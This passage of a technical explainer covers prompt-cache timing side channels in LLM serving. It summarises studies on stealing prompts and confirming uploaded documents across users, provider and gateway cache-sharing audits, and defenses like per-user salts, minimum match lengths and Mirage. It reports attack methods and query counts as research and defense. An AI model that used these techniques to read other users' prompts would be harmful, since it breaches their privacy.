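As with Alice, the chance that a hit is correct depends on how many of the attacker's guesses are true. In the experiment, the victim had uploaded half of the listed documents, so about 95% of hits would be correct. If the victim had uploaded only two of the 200, the attacker would expect about two correct hits and ten false ones.

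A correct hit shows only that some user of the application submitted the document, but that can still be valuable. Song and colleagues give the examples of a law firm whose uploads reveal that it is working on a merger, and an investment firm whose uploads show which companies it is studying. The attacker needs the same text as the victim, so the attack suits public documents such as court filings and annual reports. A watermark with the user's name on the first page could prevent a match, because the cache only reuses text that is identical from the beginning.

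DeepSeek now lets developers close this gap with a setting called `user_id`, described in its *Rate Limit & Isolation* documentation, which separates the KV caches of different users under the same developer account. The developer has to send a different value for each user, so an application like the one in the experiment, which doesn't identify its users, would not get this protection.

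## Which services share caches, and what stops the leak?

On 29 August 2024, Song and colleagues tested eleven commercial services for prefix caching. They sent each one a request that it was unlikely to have cached, then repeated the request several times and compared the times to first token (TTFTs). The requests ranged from 200 to 2,000 tokens. On seven services, responses to the repeats typically began several hundred milliseconds sooner, and their TTFT stayed about the same regardless of prompt length.

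The tests also used a high temperature of 0.9, which makes a model's word choices more random. A semantic cache would have returned the same stored answer every time. The answers differed, so the services must have run the model again, which suggests that the time savings came from the KV cache.

The paper presents these results as evidence of "KV cache sharing", but repeating one's own request shows only that a service caches prompts. A service with a separate cache for every customer would give the same result. Testing whether customers share a cache requires sending a prompt from one account and checking from another whether it is cached.

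### Do providers share caches between customers?

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran that test on 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could have cached by chance. An account in a different organization then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a new ending. They collected 250 response times this way and 250 for entirely new prompts. They attributed a difference between the two sets to caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

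Tests detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them, Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate, shared a cache across all users. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which converts text into numbers instead of answering it. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organization, as its documentation said.

The two studies overlap on seven services, although they did not always test the same model:

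| Service | Faster on repeats (Song and colleagues) | Shared between customers (Gu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) | Yes | No, only within an organization |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | No, only within an organization |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No, separate for each user |
| Deep Infra | Yes | Yes |
| Fireworks | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot | Yes | Not tested |
| SiliconFlow | Yes | Not tested |
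| Google (Gemini) | No | No caching detected |
| Groq | No | No caching detected |
| Baidu (Ernie) | No | Not tested |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | No | Not tested |

Of the five caching services that both groups tested, only two let unrelated customers share a chat model's cache. The studies disagree about DeepSeek's timing. Gu and colleagues found no measurable difference between cache hits and misses, and relied instead on the number of cached tokens that DeepSeek reports with each response.

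An audit can also miss cache sharing. On the OpenAI and Azure embedding models, the first account had to send its prompt 25 times before the test detected anything, probably because the providers spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the results were published.

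They also considered whether an attacker could read prompts token by token on these services, but could not reliably detect one extra cached token in preliminary experiments. They thought the 2024 version of the prompt stealing attack was unlikely to be a real-world threat, partly because it ran without network delay and cleared the cache with a special command. The 2025 version of the attack gave up both advantages.

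Song and colleagues studied semantic caching only by reviewing documentation. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, Amazon Bedrock and Alibaba's Platform for AI supported it, while Google's Vertex AI did not. Developers using the first three could therefore turn on a semantic cache, but the review did not establish how many did or whether their users shared one.

The large providers now document clearer cache boundaries. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organization. Anthropic separates them by workspace (a subdivision of an organization) on its own API and by organization on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. DeepSeek separates them by account and offers the `user_id` setting to separate users within an account. These rules should stop an attacker who holds a different organization's account. They don't protect users of the same application from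 each other if they share its developer's account, unless the developer separates them.

### How a gateway can undo the separation

A gateway gives its customers access to many providers through one interface, often using its own account with each provider. When it does, the provider treats all of the gateway's customers as a single customer and lets them share a cache.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested for cache sharing between accounts on OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, in November and December 2025. It used 4,096-token prompts and one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. When two accounts connected directly to a provider, they could not detect each other's prompts. When they connected through OpenRouter with its default settings, all three providers showed some sharing. The sharing disappeared when each customer gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials.

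The amount of sharing varied widely. Groq reported cached tokens in effectively every test across accounts, OpenAI in only 4.8%. At Fireworks, the evidence of sharing came from response times. Groq's response times alone did not pass Fahey's strict statistical test, so an attacker there would learn more from the cached-token count in the response. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey sent an invitation.

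Sun and colleagues examined where gateways stop distinguishing between their customers. In each test, Alice sends a long random prompt, then Bob sends the same prompt from another account. Alice repeats hers to confirm that the cache works, and Bob sends an unrelated prompt to check that the service doesn't report a hit for everything. All five open-source gateways they ran leaked Alice's prompt to Bob when both used the same provider credential, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave customers separate credentials by default.

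They also tested popular closed models on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026. Of 28 models, 12 showed cache sharing between accounts on at least one route, and these models accounted for 33.7% of the token volume in the sample. One showed no sharing, 11 gave inconclusive results and four were not tested, so the true proportion could be considerably higher.

On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words that they had planted in another account's prompt. This took 128 requests, or 16 per word, compared with 111 timed requests per token in the prompt stealing attack. The task was much easier, since they chose from only four known words at each position. The route also reported exactly how many tokens came from the cache, so they had no timing noise to average out. Some other routes report cached tokens only in blocks of 128, which hides most single-token matches.

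A gateway can't always open enough accounts to keep its customers' caches separate. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization, and OpenAI doesn't let customers create additional organizations themselves. Sun and colleagues had one gateway add a different secret identifier to each customer's OpenAI requests. Cache sharing between customers fell from three out of three trials to none, and customers could still reuse their own cached prompts. However, OpenAI provides the field that holds this identifier to help route requests, and doesn't promise that it will keep customers' caches separate.

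### Would sharing only longer matches help?

Song and colleagues propose that a server reuse another request's cache only in groups of at least *K* tokens. An attacker would then have to guess *K* tokens correctly before the response became faster. On SGLang, this would mean changing the radix tree and also changing the scheduler to ignore shorter matches when it decides which request to serve first.

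"The Early Bird Catches the Leak" tested the attack in a simulation. It measured how accurately timing could identify a match of each length, then used those error rates to simulate the attacker's measurements. The predictor proposed *K* tokens at a time.

| Minimum match (*K*) | Recovery rate | Queries per recovered token | Queries per token, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 119 | 215 |
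| 2 | 81.0% | 109 | 287 |
| 3 | 67.5% | 88 | 337 |
| 4 | 49.0% | 63 | 471 |

The two query counts move in opposite directions because only the second includes failures. At *K* = 4, the recovered tokens come mostly from stock phrases that the predictor guesses quickly, so the successes take few queries. Longer matches also produce a clearer timing difference, which let Song and colleagues take fewer samples per guess. Once the failures are included, the number of queries more than doubles.

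The attacker also loses feedback. If four independent guesses each succeeded 91.5% of the time, all four would succeed about 70% of the time. The recovery rate at *K* = 4 is only 49%, because the attacker no longer learns whether the first two tokens were right before trying the next two.

Requiring a minimum number of matching tokens before a cache is shared makes prompts harder to steal but doesn't close the channel, and Song and colleagues did not measure how much it would slow down an ordinary service. It also does nothing against an attacker checking for a document they already have, because that check matches thousands of tokens at once, far above any practical minimum.

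vLLM's blocks of 16 tokens work like a large *K*, and *Governing the KV Cache* estimates that an unknown block has about 10⁸³ possible values. But if the block contains a familiar template and an eight-digit account number, only 10⁸ possibilities remain, and checking one particular account takes a single request.

### What the serving programs changed

SGLang's developers responded positively to the disclosure in 2024. When Song and colleagues wrote their paper, they were still working with the developers on a solution. Sun and colleagues report that SGLang now has an option to separate cache entries.

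vLLM's advisory, CVE-2025-46570, lists the problem as fixed in version 0.9.0. The severity ratings in OSV's record of the advisory work out to 2.6 out of 10. They treat the attack as difficult to carry out, dependent on another user's actions, and limited in what it reveals. The advisory's timing results also come from a test with blocks of only two tokens. With the usual 16, the eight-token match that its testers detected so easily would not produce a cache hit at all.

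vLLM also offers a cache salt, and Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, note that its documentation gives timing attacks as a reason for using one. The salt is a value that vLLM includes when it computes the first block's hash, which changes every later hash in the chain too. Two identical prompts then share cache entries only if they carry the same salt.

vLLM accepts a salt with each request but doesn't require one, so the protection depends on whoever sets it. An operator who upgrades without using salts still has a shared cache. The operator also has to derive the salt from the user's login and keep it secret. If users could choose their own salts, an attacker who knew the victim's could send the same one.

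### How much sharing can a safe system keep?

Giving each user a separate cache removes the direct leak, but it reduces performance more when users have more text in common. Gu and colleagues expect the loss to be small because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. That is less true of coding agents, which put thousands of tokens of standard instructions and tool descriptions before each user's request.

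Sun and colleagues modeled the cost of separating customers' caches by placing five public agent prompts in front of 5,713 requests from real conversations. Complete separation cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as sharing everything. Sharing only the public prompts, and separating customers before the first private token, cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than full sharing. These figures use representative token prices and leave out effects on server capacity.

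*Governing the KV Cache* proposes a similar division in its scheme, KVGov. The server derives a secret salt from each customer's identity and can add it where the shared text ends instead of at the beginning. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the server would process 8 blocks instead of 133. The paper estimates that this keeps 93% of the time saved by full sharing, and 63% with 1,500 shared tokens, but it tested the defense only in simulation.

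If an application's secret system prompt counts as shared text, other customers can still test guesses against it. To prevent this, the developer would have to mark the prompt as private or limit its sharing to the application's own users.

Two other systems decide what to share while they run. One of them, SafeKV, keeps new cache blocks private until a detector judges them safe (Sun and Xiao). If the detector wrongly clears a block, its contents can leak. Blocks it wrongly keeps private can't speed up responses for other users.

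CacheSolidarity records which user created each cache block. It allows the first reuse by another user, then flags the block and restricts later reuse. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse than with full isolation. The restriction makes it harder for an attacker to extend a guess token by token, but the first reuse can still confirm that somebody sent a text the attacker already knows. Sun and Xiao detected that first hit with a true positive rate about 98 percentage points above the false positive rate. They could also detect the flags almost as reliably.

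*Mirage* leaves the cache shared and delays the answers to suspicious requests. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after a sensitive prefix. By default, the first gets a normal response, and a second one soon after triggers the delay. Mirage then delays any response under that prefix that would otherwise arrive sooner than a slow cache miss. It delays every token of an answer by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't reveal a cache hit. It also shuffles the order of simultaneous answers, because PromptPeek exploits that order.

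In tests on three model families, Mirage reduced the success rate of three published attacks to nearly that of guessing. It handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as the isolation defenses, because the GPU still skipped the cached work. On a model with 14 billion parameters, isolation raised the median TTFT for ordinary users by about 45% at moderate load.

One undelayed guess reveals little about a long unknown prompt, but it is enough to check for a known document. Mirage also keeps a separate count for each logged-in user, so an attacker with several accounts would apparently get one undelayed guess on each. A provider can set the allowance to zero to delay the first request too, but this also slows responses for honest users. Mirage doesn't hide token counts, so an attacker could still detect cache hits on services that report those counts.

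### Why a delayed answer can still leak

A cache hit still saves GPU time when the server delays the answer. Sun and Xiao showed that the saved time goes to the requests waiting behind it. In their test on vLLM, a hit of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

The attacker sends a probe with a burst of short requests before and after it, each limited to one token of output. The server processes requests in steps, and answers that finish in the same step arrive together. The attacker can therefore count the steps to tell whether the server skipped work on the probe, without measuring the probe's response time.

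With realistic background traffic at up to half of one server's capacity, this method detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more with a true positive rate at least 98 percentage points above the false positive rate. When the probe's own time to first token was used instead, the difference was at most 19 points for texts of 1,024 tokens, with traffic at a quarter and half of capacity. Background traffic can therefore hide the signal in the probe's own time to first token without hiding this one.

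The attack works only if other requests rarely interrupt the burst. The attacker also needs the complete text, so the attack doesn't recover an unknown prompt. The difference for 1,024-token texts fell to between 60 and 71 points with four servers and routing that favors cached prefixes. Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service.

They did not test Mirage either, but it keeps the GPU working at full speed while it holds back an answer, which is the property their attack exploits. Random delays would have to be long. To bring the difference down to 10 points on an idle server, they had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds.

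Sun and Xiao also proved a more general limit. If no user can detect another's cached text at all, then no user within the provider's rate limits can get faster or cheaper service from another's cached text. The provider could still save energy by skipping the repeated computation, but it would have to leave the GPU idle for the time saved.

They recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another, set by whichever part of the system can identify those users. In the document test on DeepSeek, that would be the summarization application, because DeepSeek saw only the developer's account.
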